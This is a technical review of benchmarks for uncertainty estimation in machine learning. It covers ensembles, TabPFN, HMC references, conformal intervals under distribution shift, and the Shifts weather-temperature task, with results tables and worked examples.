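*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) describes an ensemble of M narrow subnetworks that are contained in one network but exchange no information. Grouped convolutions, in which each group of filters processes only its own inputs, let the hardware train and run all the subnetworks at once. Each subnetwork has α/M times the width of the original network. Since the number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, the whole ensemble has about M × (α/M)² = α²/M times as many weights as the original. For example, four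 subnetworks with α = 2 are each half as wide as the original, and together they have about as many weights. Unlike BatchEnsemble's members, the subnetworks can learn entirely different weights, but each has less capacity than a full-sized network.

### Pretrained models for tables

For tabular data, a newer type of model needs no training by the user at all. TabPFN is a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) that its developers trained on a very large number of synthetic tables. The user gives it a labelled table together with the rows to predict, and it returns a predictive distribution for each. The work that other methods do once, during training, TabPFN does at prediction time. With N labelled rows and Q rows to predict, its computation grows roughly as

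N × (N + Q).

*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN 2.5 with Gaussian processes at default settings. The table gives medians over 20 training sets. The interval score is for 95% intervals and is divided by the target's standard deviation; lower is better. The first four problems are mathematical test functions with little noise. The times cover training and 5,000 predictions for those four problems, and training and 3,000 predictions for the last two.

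| Problem | Training rows | Interval score: Gaussian process / TabPFN | Seconds: Gaussian process on CPU / TabPFN on GPU / TabPFN on CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing Weight | 100 | 0.073 / 0.167 | 1.1 / 1.4 / 22 |
| Buckling | 40 | 1.567 / 0.656 | 9.6 / 1.1 / 13 |
| Griewank | 1,600 | 0.047 / 0.970 | 825 / 4.8 / 119 |
| Rosenbrock | 1,600 | 1.997 / 1.071 | 592 / 4.8 / 119 |
| Elevators | 720 | 1.685 / 1.327 | 44 / 1.2 / – |
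| Pumadyn | 1,280 | 0.950 / 1.137 | 423 / 2.5 / – |

Neither the Gaussian process nor TabPFN has consistently better intervals. The Gaussian process did much better on Griewank, where its kernel suits the function, and much worse on Rosenbrock, where a different kernel improved its results considerably. On Buckling, it had the smaller error (0.174 against 0.419, relative to the standard deviation), but its intervals were much too narrow, and penalties for values outside them made up 97% of its interval score. TabPFN's intervals were wide and contained almost all the values.

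The speed comparison depends heavily on the hardware. On Griewank, TabPFN was 171 times as fast as the Gaussian process when it ran on a graphics processor, but only seven times as fast when both used an ordinary processor. On Wing Weight, the Gaussian process was 20 times as fast as TabPFN on the ordinary processor. The number of predictions also matters: with 100 labelled rows, predicting 5,000 rows takes about 25 times as much computation by the formula as predicting 100, though fixed overheads make the difference in seconds smaller. A trained Gaussian process makes further predictions quickly, so it suits a user who fits once and scores many candidates, while TabPFN suits a user whose data change often and who needs few predictions each time.

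These times will soon be out of date. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that the new version was at least as fast as its predecessor and, at some table sizes, more than twice as fast. Recent versions can also store the processed training table, which avoids repeating the N × N part of the work for later queries.

*TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on calibration, from 11 pretrained models tested on 160 classification and 81 regression datasets with at most 5,000 training rows each. Without recalibration, the regression models' 90% intervals usually contained close to 90% of the true values and were narrower than those of the older methods. Coverage was lower in the worst-covered part of the input space, though only slightly for the best models. Conformal prediction did not reliably close that gap.

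Like other networks, these models can average several ensemble members, but each member adds computation to every prediction. When Zhao and colleagues went from one member to 32, the median Brier score improved for all 11 classifiers, and the median CRPS improved for all seven regression models that output distributions. Most of the improvement came from the first few members. Calibration improved for only five of the 11 classifiers, as measured by a classwise form of ECE, and for only three of the seven regression models, as measured by a test of the whole distribution.

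The models are useful beyond ordinary tables. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) applied TabPFN to the outputs of frozen image and text networks. TabPFN had the best average rank on NLL and ECE, but logistic regression, a far simpler method, was slightly more accurate.

### Timing methods fairly

Large benchmarks have measured computing requirements in several ways. *Uncertainty Baselines* (2021) collects 83 reference implementations covering 19 methods and nine benchmarks, and its measures include prediction latency as well as accuracy and calibration error. The software library by Lafage and colleagues counts parameters and arithmetic operations. Like the formulas in Google's 2019 table of computing requirements, these counts are the same on every machine, but they do not measure how long a method takes to run.

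Measured seconds have the opposite weakness, because other activity on the system can affect them. *URL* (2023), a benchmark of uncertainty estimates that transfer to new datasets, reports training times from 22% below to 28% above those of an ordinary classifier. It advises treating these as rough indicators, since other traffic on the storage network may have affected them. A fair study should therefore repeat its timings on an otherwise idle machine, name the processor and publish operation counts too. If one method uses a graphics processor (GPU), the study should time its rivals on the same one or report both CPU and GPU times, as Johnson and colleagues did for TabPFN.

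Batch size can change the result of a comparison even on the same machine. Ensemble members can run in parallel with little delay only while the processor has spare capacity, which it usually has with a single image but not with hundreds. Studies should therefore time the batch sizes used in practice, such as single inputs for a vehicle and large batches for an archive of scans.

Studies should also state whether ensemble members run in parallel. Zamyatin and colleagues trained on one graphics processor, where the deep ensemble took 75 minutes and BatchEnsemble took 61. With four processors, the deep ensemble's separate networks could finish in about 19 minutes, while BatchEnsemble's work would first have to be divided among the processors. The deep ensemble would still use 75 minutes of total processor time, so studies should report both elapsed and total time.

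Tuning time belongs in a separate column so that readers can see how long a single run takes, which the 2015 table for probabilistic backpropagation did not show. Johnson and colleagues avoided the problem by using default settings, but this weakened the Gaussian process on some problems. Pretraining time should also be mentioned. TabPFN's reported runtime of a few seconds excludes it, which is reasonable for a user who downloads the model but not for someone who would have to train one.

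Finally, a plot of quality against compute, with one curve per method, shows which method is best at each budget, which a single score at one budget cannot. Training and prediction need separate plots. In the VGG16 example, the snapshot ensemble saves about 9,500 training passes over 50,000 images but needs 66 more network runs for every prediction than the separately trained networks. If training on one image takes as much compute as three network runs, the extra runs use up the saving after about 20 million predictions, and from then on the separately trained networks need less compute in total.

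## Benchmarks in which the correct uncertainty is known

Every score described so far relies on one observed outcome per input. Suppose two models both predict a strength of 10 for a new concrete mix, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 3, and the measured strength is 11. That result is consistent with both predictions. A laboratory would have to make and test the same mix many times to learn which standard deviation was right. The earlier benchmarks pool many inputs, so they test the standard deviations only on average.

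Researchers can get a reference answer by inventing a problem whose answer they can calculate, using enormous amounts of computation to approximate the exact Bayesian answer to a real problem, or collecting labels from many people for each input.

### Synthetic problems with a calculable answer

Schmähling, Martin and Elster (2021), in *A framework for benchmarking uncertainty in deep regression*, built problems that are hard for a neural network but easy for classical statistics. The target has the form

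y = γ₁G₁(x) + … + γₚGₚ(x) + noise,

where the functions G are nonlinear, the coefficients γ are fixed, and the noise is Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ. The network sees only inputs and targets. The reference method, Bayesian linear regression, also knows the functions and has to estimate only the coefficients. With a flat prior, its uncertainty about the noise-free curve at a new input x* is

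standard deviation = σ √( G(x*)ᵀ V G(x*) ), where V = ( Σ G(xᵢ) G(xᵢ)ᵀ )⁻¹.

For example, suppose the only function is sin x and the squared sines of the training inputs add up to 25, so V is 0.04. If σ is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.15 where sin x = 1. It is zero where sin x = 0, because the curve passes through zero there whatever the coefficient is.

This construction lets researchers test coverage at a single input. Schmähling and colleagues kept the training inputs fixed, drew new noise 50 times, retrained every network each time, and counted how often the true curve lay within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction. The reference method provably has 95% coverage at every input. The test concerns only epistemic uncertainty, because the intervals are for the curve, not for a new noisy measurement.

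The methods were three forms of dropout (the ordinary one and two that learn the dropout rate) and three deep ensembles of 120 networks each. One ensemble used standard training, one also trained on adversarial examples (inputs altered to increase the loss), and one trained each network on a bootstrap sample of the data.

In the first experiment, the curve was a sum of four sine waves of similar frequency, with 50 training points between −4 and 4. Raising the frequency made the problem more complex and increased all the networks' errors. Dropout's uncertainty hardly changed, so its coverage fell far below 95%. The adversarial and bootstrap ensembles widened their intervals as their errors grew. Their coverage stayed near 95% but approached 100% at high frequencies, where the intervals were too wide. At x = −5.11, outside the training range, only the ensembles had wide enough intervals.

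The second experiment varied the number of inputs. Each input contributed linear, squared and fourth-power terms. Each extra input multiplied the number of training points by nine, from 100 with one input to 72,900 with four. Inside the training range, ordinary dropout covered the true value about 80% of the time, and coverage for the other two forms of dropout fell as inputs were added. The adversarial and bootstrap ensembles again overestimated the uncertainty. At a point where every input was about −4.3, just beyond the training limit of −4, all the network methods, including the ensembles, had poor coverage.

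Short training may partly explain dropout's weakness. At the lowest complexity, training took 300 passes over the data, and most methods updated the weights only once per pass. The bootstrap ensemble used half-size batches, so it made about twice as many updates. In the 2018 rerun of the UCI experiments, longer training alone improved dropout considerably on small datasets.

The reference is also a demanding standard for interval size. Schmähling and colleagues prove that if a prediction is unbiased and its stated uncertainty is smaller than the reference's, that uncertainty must be smaller than the prediction's own root-mean-square error. However, an uncertainty smaller than that error is not necessarily smaller than the reference's. A network must learn the shape of the curve as well as the coefficients, so its intervals should normally be wider than those of a method that knows the shape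 in advance. It is therefore fair to expect 95% coverage from a network, but not intervals as narrow as the reference's.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference

For real data, nobody knows the functions G. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to approximate the exact Bayesian answer for modern networks. HMC treats a network's weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where more probable weights lie lower. It gives the particle a random push, follows its motion in small steps, then accepts or rejects its final position as the next sample. Each step requires computing the gradient over the whole training set.

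The method ran on 512 TPUs with a 20-layer network and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, 80 per chip. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and each step was a full pass over the data, so three separate runs, or chains, of 290 samples each needed about 61 million passes. That is enough to train about 150,000 ordinary networks at 400 passes each.

Even this reference is approximate, because its three chains had not fully converged. Fully converged chains would all give the same predictions. A standard diagnostic found little difference between the chains for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, but the distributions of some weights clearly differed between chains.

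The table compares HMC with methods that need less computation. Agreement is the share of images for which a method and HMC choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over images. If HMC gives two classes 70% and 30% and another method gives them 60% and 40%, the two agree, with a total variation of 0.1. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two, which shows roughly how close a good approximation could come. SGLD, like SGHMC, samples weights using small batches of data.

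| Method | Clean images: accuracy / agreement / total variation | Corrupted images: accuracy / agreement / total variation |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% / 94.0% / 0.074 | 70.9% / 86.0% / 0.133 |
| Single network | 83.4% / 85.5% / 0.190 | 71.0% / 72.0% / 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% / 91.5% / 0.115 | 77.0% / 79.3% / 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% / 88.8% / 0.136 | 75.4% / 75.5% / 0.245 |
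| SGLD | 89.3% / 91.5% / 0.110 | 78.8% / 78.0% / 0.214 |
| SGHMC | 89.4% / 92.0% / 0.109 | 78.2% / 79.0% / 0.203 |
| SGHMC with a cyclical learning rate | 89.6% / 92.7% / 0.099 | 76.4% / 80.9% / 0.194 |

Deep ensembles, which many researchers regard as non-Bayesian, came closer to the Bayesian answer than mean-field variational inference, which is designed to approximate it directly. The paper also states that ensembles beat SGLD and SGHMC on total variation for clean images, but in its table they are slightly worse (0.115, against 0.110 for SGLD and 0.109 for SGHMC).

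HMC also predicted well on data like the training data. It had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on the clean CIFAR images. On five UCI regression datasets, it usually had the lowest RMSE and the best log-likelihood.

### When the exact answer predicts badly

On corrupted images, HMC was the least accurate method in the table, almost eight points behind SGLD. This is a serious objection to using HMC as the standard of correct uncertainty. The exact Bayesian answer is correct only given the model, the prior and the training data, and none of these describes blur or sensor noise. Choosing the sampling method closest to HMC would mean using SGHMC with a cyclical learning rate, which was 2.4 points less accurate than SGLD on these images.

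Suppose, for example, that one pixel is black (zero) in every training image. The data contain no information about the weights attached to that pixel, so their exact posterior is the same as the prior, and HMC draws them at random from it. If noise later brightens the pixel, those random weights disturb the prediction. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would have pushed them towards zero. Real photographs seldom have such pixels, but they contain patterns that hardly vary in training and change under corruption.

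Izmailov and colleagues found that sampling from a "cold" posterior made HMC much more robust. A cold posterior is the posterior density raised to a power greater than 1, which concentrates it on the most probable weights. But it is no longer the exact Bayesian posterior, so the improvement supports the objection.

### The 2021 approximate inference competition

The same research led to a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The competition aimed to measure how faithfully practical methods approximate HMC, according to the organisers' page, *neurips bdl competition* (2021). The final version of the light track used only CIFAR-10. The extended track added retinal photographs, small medical images from MedMNIST, and UCI-Gap, a regression task with a gap in the training data.

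Entrants had to use the organisers' network for each dataset, so nobody could win by designing a better one. According to the submission guide, *Getting Started*, they submitted class probabilities for the images and 1,000 draws from the predictive distribution for every UCI test input. They did not get the test labels. The competition's FAQ, *Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning*, allows data augmentation but warns that the HMC reference does not use it, so an entrant who used it could make a network more accurate and get a lower score.

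For regression, the score was the Wasserstein distance between an entry's draws and HMC's. When both sets have the same number of draws, this is the root-mean-square difference between corresponding values after sorting each set. For example, the distance between the draws 1, 2, 3 and 3, 4, 5 is 2. Unlike log-likelihood, this score does not require the true outcome, so it can test the predicted uncertainty inside a gap even if no measurement is available there.

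*Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) lists the scores of the top three entries.

| Entry | CIFAR-10: agreement / total variation | MedMNIST: agreement / total variation | UCI: Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IVON (first) | 78.7% / 0.198 | 88.4% / 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Multi-SWAG (second) | 77.8% / 0.219 | 89.0% / 0.098 | 0.166 |
| Sequential anchored ensemble (third) | 77.3% / 0.210 | 87.5% / 0.107 | 0.116 |

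*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) describes IVON as a form of mean-field variational inference that learns the variances implicitly, which halves the number of parameters to train. The winning entry had a clear lead only on the regression task, and Multi-SWAG was slightly ahead of it on MedMNIST. The competition's CIFAR-10 figures are much lower than those in the earlier HMC study, but the competition used a different network, so the difference does not show that the entries were worse approximations.

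The organisers' paper, *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), reports that there were hundreds of submissions and that all the winning entries represented several separate regions of plausible weights. This suggests that covering several regions matters more than describing one precisely, and helps to explain why deep ensembles had come so close to HMC. The ranking is good evidence of how closely each entry matches HMC, but the results on corrupted images show that users cannot rely on it to choose an entry for shifted data.

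### Many labels for each input

If 51 people classify the same photograph and 40 choose "cat", their vote shares estimate the distribution of labels for that photograph. Researchers can check a model's predictions against such data one input at a time, without a Bayesian model as the reference. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) call these first-order data in *probly*, a Python package and benchmark released in November. Their comparison covers only classification, not regression intervals.

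*probly* compares 23 methods on tasks with ordinary labels, but its main first-order experiments, on three datasets, include only three methods. All three predict credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, and each uses ten networks. These experiments therefore do not rank dropout against ordinary deep ensembles. The results on tasks with ordinary labels resemble those of earlier studies. On ImageNet, the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of rejected images was 0.935 for a deep ensemble, 0.927 for a single network and 0.921 for dropout.

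A credal set can give a probability range for each class, such as 60–75% for "cat", taken from the lowest and highest predictions of the ten networks. The set covers an image if every class's share of the votes falls within that class's range. The table gives this coverage, the average width of the ranges, and the total variation between the networks' average prediction and the votes. Each cell lists results for three ways of building the set, in the order credal ensembling, credal wrapper and credal relative likelihood.

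| Dataset | Coverage | Average width | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone, 7,240 microscope images | 3.6% / 2.9% / 4.5% | 0.12 / 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.22 / 0.22 / 0.24 |
| QualityMRI, 310 scans | 26.7% / 23.3% / 83.3% | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.67 | 0.17 / 0.17 / 0.21 |
| Synthetic coloured shapes | 30.5% / 29.6% / 8.4% | 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.20 / 0.30 |

The sets rarely contained the observed distribution. The one exception, relative likelihood on QualityMRI, had ranges so wide that they ruled out little.

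Some of these failures probably come from the votes. MiceBone has about 15 labels per image. Suppose annotators would split evenly between two classes in the long run, and a method correctly predicts a range of 45–55% for each. The votes fall within that range only if they split seven to eight, which happens 39% of the time. Even a perfect prediction of 50% would differ from the observed share by 10 points on average. Unanimous votes cause a different problem. The benchmark allows a tolerance of only half a percentage point, so if all the annotators choose one class and the highest prediction for it is 99%, the set counts as a miss. The low coverage is therefore weaker evidence against the methods than it seems. CIFAR-10H, which the benchmark also uses, has about 51 labels per image and is less noisy.

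Hofman and colleagues used four conformal methods to produce sets of candidate classes with a target coverage of 90%. They then checked whether the classes in each image's set had together received at least 90% of that image's votes. On the synthetic shapes, average coverage was 89–90%, but only 61–64% of the images met this threshold. On MiceBone, average coverage was about 90%, and 74–79% of the images met it. These results are consistent with the conformal guarantee, which applies to average coverage. Researchers could not have measured the per-image shortfall directly with only one label per image.

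A set can pass without being useful. On QualityMRI, the share of images that passed equals the average set size minus one for every method (for example, 72% with an average size of 1.72). This is expected if there are two quality classes and only sets containing both pass. Such a set contains all the votes but gives no information about the scan.

The benchmark also shows how much a ranking can depend on the formula for uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues kept the same trained BatchEnsemble networks but replaced an entropy-based measure of epistemic uncertainty with one that counts only disagreement about the top class. The AUC for separating ImageNet photographs from one set of unfamiliar images, NINCO, fell from 81.8% to 55.0%, close to guessing. The second measure is zero whenever all the ensemble members choose the same class, which they usually do.

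### What a higher test log-likelihood can prove

Without any of these references, researchers have often used test log-likelihood to argue that a new method approximates the Bayesian posterior (the exact distribution over the weights) more closely. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) tested this argument on problems small enough to run HMC on. The first target was y = 0.1x³ plus noise, with training inputs from −4 to −1 and from 1 to 4, and test inputs across the whole range.

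Probabilistic backpropagation (PBP) and HMC predicted the same mean, but PBP was far more confident in the gap. PBP had the better log-likelihood, −0.25 against −0.42 for HMC, because the true curve happened to run close to the predicted mean and so PBP's unjustified confidence improved its score.

On a second target, a wavy curve with only two training points in the middle region, the same tendency was disastrous.

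| Method | RMSE | Log-likelihood | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.85 | −1.40 | 86% |
| PBP | 2.92 | −106.78 | 32% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask separately whether the model suits the data and whether the algorithm has computed that model's posterior accurately. If the true function were drawn at random from the model's prior, the exact posterior would give the best log-likelihood on average over many functions and datasets, but an inaccurate approximation can still score higher on a single function.

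Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, found the same problem in linear regression. They drew 100 points with inputs from a standard Gaussian and

y = x + noise, with noise variance 1 + log(1 + eˣ).

They then fitted a straight line with a model that wrongly assumed a noise variance of 1 everywhere. The exact posterior gave a 95% interval for the slope of 0.63 to 1.07, which correctly indicates that y rises with x. When they gradually widened an accurate approximation of this posterior, the test log-likelihood on 10,000 new points kept improving. The version with the highest test log-likelihood had an interval of −0.29 to 1.99, so a researcher using it could not have ruled out a slope of zero.

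A rough calculation explains the improvement. The true noise variance averages about 1.8. The narrow interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.11 for the slope, which gives the model an average predictive variance of only about 1.03. The wide interval implies a standard deviation of 0.58 for the slope. If the intercept is equally uncertain, the average predictive variance rises to about 1.7. The false uncertainty about the line therefore makes up for most of the missing noise variance and raises the expected log-likelihood by about 0.1.

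Deshpande and colleagues also give cases where the model with the higher log-likelihood has the worse RMSE. The 2016 comparison of deep ensembles with dropout on the Energy dataset is a real example.

Log-likelihood is still a reasonable score for forecasts. As Deshpande and colleagues explain, its expected value equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the predictive distribution is from the true one. With enough test data from the same source, a higher value therefore means that the predictive distribution is closer to the true one by this measure, even if the model is wrong. In their example, the widened posterior is the better choice for predicting new values of y, but not for learning whether x affects y.

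Most users of neural networks want predictions, not individual weights, so for them a method that predicts better than the exact posterior is a better method. Checking a method against HMC is most justified where test data are missing, as in the gap in Yao and colleagues' first problem. There, PBP got a higher log-likelihood by being more confident than its training data justified, and the second problem shows the harm such confidence can do.

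## Image and weather regression on data from new places and times

Google's 2019 benchmark showed that classifiers lose calibration when their images change, but it did not test regression. In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) ran a similar test for prediction intervals. They trained networks to predict a number from an image and adjusted the intervals to cover 90% of a validation set. They then measured coverage on images from other hospitals or countries, or with target values in a different range.

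### Eight image tasks

The benchmark has eight main datasets, each with 6,592 to 20,614 training images of 64 × 64 pixels. The validation images come from the same source as the training images, but the test images usually do not.

| Dataset | Quantity to predict | Training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | Number of cells in a synthetic microscope image | 51 to 150 cells | 1 to 200 cells |
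| ChairAngle-Tails | Angle of a computer-drawn chair | 15° to 75° | 0° to 90° |
| AssetWealth | Wealth index of a region, from a satellite image | One group of African countries | Other African countries |
| VentricularVolume | Volume of the heart's left ventricle, from ultrasound | End of a contraction, when the volume is small | Just before a contraction, when it is large |
| BrainTumourPixels | Size of a tumour in a slice of a brain scan | Random scans | Other random scans |
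| SkinLesionPixels | Size of a skin lesion | Austria | Australia |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | Area of cell nuclei in stained tissue | Two collections | A third, from other institutions |
| AerialBuildingPixels | Area covered by buildings | Austin and Chicago | Rural West Tyrol, Austria |

The two synthetic tasks also have versions without shift, called Cells and ChairAngle, and versions with a gap in the middle of the training range.

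### Setting the intervals on validation data

Gustafsson and colleagues compared five methods: a network with one output and an interval of constant width, an ensemble of five such networks, a Gaussian network that outputs a mean and a variance, an ensemble of five Gaussian networks, and quantile regression.

Every method except the first produces its own intervals, which then receive a conformal adjustment. For a validation image with true value y and interval from l to u, the score is

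score = max(l − y, y − u).

If the interval runs from 40 to 60, a true value of 63 scores 3 and a true value of 55 scores −5. Each method then extends both ends of every interval by Q, the 90th percentile of its scores. With Q = 2, the interval from 40 to 60 becomes 38 to 62. A negative Q narrows the intervals. All five methods are therefore forms of conformal prediction, and all cover 90% of the validation images by construction. The table gives their coverage on the test images.

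| Dataset | Constant width | Ensemble | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells (no shift) | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| ChairAngle (no shift) | 91% | 91% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Cells-Tails | 55% | 50% | 54% | 59% | 52% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 62% | 61% | 62% | 62% | 66% |
| AssetWealth | 87% | 87% | 84% | 87% | 82% |
| VentricularVolume | 60% | 71% | 73% | 80% | 71% |
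| BrainTumourPixels | 89% | 88% | 87% | 87% | 88% |
| SkinLesionPixels | 71% | 74% | 80% | 82% | 72% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 84% | 81% | 59% | 55% | 68% |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 64% | 77% | 70% | 81% | 76% |

Without shift, the adjustment works because the validation and test images are random draws from one collection. About 10% of the validation scores exceed Q, so about 10% of the test scores do too. Under shift, the test errors can be much larger, but Q stays the same because it is calculated only from validation images. On the heart images, the constant-width intervals extend about 24 millilitres either side of the prediction, which covered 90% of the validation errors but only 60% of the test errors. The mathematical guarantee does not apply here because it requires the test and validation data to be exchangeable.

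In the chair data, two thirds of the angles lie within the training range of 15° to 75°, so 90% coverage there and none elsewhere would give 60% overall. Four of the five methods had 61% or 62% coverage. If they kept 90% coverage inside the training range, their intervals must have missed nearly every chair outside it.

On the six real datasets, the two kinds of ensemble had the highest average coverage, about 80% and 79%, compared with 76% for each of the other methods. No method reached 90% on any of the six. The shortfall on the brain scans is small and may be partly due to chance, since the thousands of slices come from only 484 scans and neighbouring slices look alike.

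Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why constant-width intervals did far better than Gaussian ones on the tissue images. Interval lengths on the test data would show whether the Gaussian networks became too confident on the new stains, but the benchmark reports lengths only for validation data. On that data, the ensemble's intervals were always shorter than the constant-width ones. On the heart images, for example, they averaged 42 millilitres, compared with 47 for the constant-width intervals.

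Geographic distance did not clearly predict the loss of coverage when images from Kitsap County in Washington State, or from Vienna, replaced the West Tyrol images. The increase in the network's average error from validation to test predicted the loss better, except on the tissue images, but measuring it requires labelled test data. Gustafsson and colleagues also widened the range of cell counts in steps, and coverage fell with each step. Lawal and colleagues later used a similar graded design for engineering tables.

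### Declining unusual inputs

A model could also decline the inputs on which its intervals are likely to fail, much like the referrals in retinal screening. Gustafsson and colleagues tried three ways of choosing these inputs for the Gaussian network:

- Feature density fits a mixture of four Gaussians to the network's internal features on the training images and declines images in regions of low density.
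- Nearest neighbours declines images whose features are far from those of the ten most similar training images.
- Predicted variance declines images for which the network states a large variance.

In each case the cut-off is the 95th percentile of the score on validation images, so the model should answer about 95% of images when there is no shift. The table gives the share of test images the model answered and the coverage on those images.

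| Dataset | Coverage on all images | Feature density: answered / coverage | Nearest neighbours: answered / coverage | Predicted variance: answered / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 54% | 54% / 89% | 57% / 86% | 69% / 69% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 62% | 66% / 90% | 70% / 86% | 92% / 65% |
| AssetWealth | 84% | 94% / 85% | 93% / 85% | 93% / 85% |
| VentricularVolume | 73% | 71% / 75% | 91% / 74% | 69% / 75% |
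| SkinLesionPixels | 80% | 85% / 82% | 93% / 81% | 78% / 80% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | 59% | 91% / 60% | 85% / 61% | 100% / 59% |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 70% | 65% / 77% | 84% / 65% | 71% / 73% |

Feature density almost solved the synthetic problems. On the chairs it accepted 66% of inputs, close to the two thirds that lie within the training range. On real images it rejected many inputs for little benefit. Coverage on rejected images, calculated from the table's unrounded figures, was about 14% on Cells-Tails but 68% on the heart images, compared with 75% on the accepted heart images. The rejected heart images were therefore only slightly more likely to have intervals that missed the true value.

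Declining to predict on some inputs can reduce coverage. When the Gaussian ensemble declined the 31% of heart images on which its members disagreed most, coverage fell from 80% to 76% on the remaining images. Disagreement widens an ensemble's intervals, so many of the declined images probably had intervals wide enough to contain the true value.

### Calibrating on a few new examples

Even a few labels from the new setting can restore the conformal guarantee. In *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction*, Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron (2026) left the trained model unchanged and calibrated its intervals on 5 to 50 examples from the same source as the test data. Their datasets include the heart images and a set of face photographs used to estimate age.

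The remaining problem is width. Suppose a model underestimates every age by 15 to 25 years. An ordinary conformal interval is centred on the prediction, so it must extend about 25 years in both directions. Adding the average error of 20 years to the prediction first would reduce the half-width to about 5. But an average over a few examples is noisy, and the correction can widen the intervals of a model that had no such bias. One version of the new method therefore uses

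centre = prediction + a × average error,

where a is near 0 if the average error could easily be chance and near 1 if it is clearly real.

In the face experiment, the model was trained on people aged 18 to 50. With 50 calibration examples from people over 50, ordinary conformal intervals were 2.5 times as wide as they were for the training ages. The new method's intervals were about a third as wide as the ordinary ones. With only five examples from the training ages, its intervals were 8% wider than the ordinary ones, compared with 16% wider when the full average error was always added.

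The coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, which matters when the sets are this small. For ordinary conformal intervals, the standard deviation of coverage across sets is about 8 percentage points with ten examples and about 4 points with 50.

### Weather in other seasons and climates

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) describes a weather task with 123 inputs and 3.1 million training rows, about six times as many as in Year, the largest table of the 2015 regression protocol. The task is to predict the air temperature two metres above the ground at one of about 8,000 weather stations. The inputs include forecasts from three numerical weather models, so the learned model mostly corrects and combines existing forecasts.

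The data come from the technology company Yandex and cover September 2018 to September 2019. The training rows end on 8 April and come from tropical, dry and mild temperate climates. About half of the 1.1 million test rows come from the same period and climates as the training rows. The rest date from 14 May to 8 July and come from snow and polar climates. Models do not receive the climate type as an input.

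Malinin and colleagues score models with an error-retention curve, which treats the model and a human expert as a team:

1. Sort the test predictions from most to least uncertain.
2. Compute the mean squared error with all predictions kept.
3. Replace the most uncertain prediction with the true value, so that its error becomes zero, and recompute the mean over all test points.
4. Continue until every prediction has been replaced, and plot the mean error against the share of predictions kept.

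The score, R-AUC, is the area under this curve, and lower is better. The replaced points stay in the average as zeros, unlike in the sparsification curve described earlier.

Four forecasts with squared errors of 16, 4, 3 and 1 have a mean squared error of 6, which is where the curve starts. If the uncertainties rank the errors perfectly, the curve falls to 2, 1, 0.25 and 0, and the area under it is 1.56. If they rank the errors in reverse, it falls to 5.75, 5, 4 and 0, and the area is 4.44. A random order gives a straight line on average, with an area of 3. Halving all the squared errors would halve each area without changing the ranking.

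R-AUC therefore improves when the forecasts are better or when their errors are ranked better. Malinin and colleagues wanted a measure that rewards both because a model can be accurate on some shifted rows and inaccurate on some familiar ones. For safety, each prediction should be either accurate or marked as uncertain, whether or not the input has shifted.

### Separating accuracy from ranking

The baselines were CatBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, and FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. The CatBoost ensemble has ten members. A random ranking gives an R-AUC of half the mean squared error, so the last column shows R-AUC as a percentage of that amount, calculated from the published RMSE. This percentage measures the ranking alone, and 100% means no better than random.

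| Model | RMSE in °C: familiar / shifted / all | R-AUC | Share of the random-ranking area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CatBoost model | 1.60 / 2.60 / 2.16 | 2.320 | 99% |
| CatBoost ensemble | 1.52 / 2.37 / 2.00 | 1.335 | 67% |
| One FT-Transformer | 1.62 / 2.40 / 2.05 | 1.386 | 66% |
| FT-Transformer with Monte Carlo dropout | 1.59 / 2.34 / 2.01 | 1.321 | 65% |
| FT-Transformer ensemble | 1.51 / 2.24 / 1.92 | 1.168 | 63% |
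| Both ensembles combined | 1.48 / 2.25 / 1.91 | 1.151 | 63% |

A single CatBoost model's uncertainty estimates ranked its squared errors barely better than chance. A few large, confident errors may be the cause, because squaring gives them great weight. An ensemble of ten CatBoost models reduced mean squared error by 14% and R-AUC by 42%, so most of the improvement in R-AUC came from better ranking. The FT-Transformer ensemble's R-AUC was 13% lower than the CatBoost ensemble's and its mean squared error was 8% lower, so more than half of that further improvement in R-AUC came from better accuracy.

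R-AUC alone does not show this difference. *More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) describes a public competition on the task that ranked 73 submissions only by R-AUC. Bondarenko's winning ensemble scored 1.141, while the organisers' CatBoost ensemble came 55th. The leaderboard does not show whether his networks forecast the temperature better or ranked their errors better. The combined baseline in the table, at 1.151, would have placed third.

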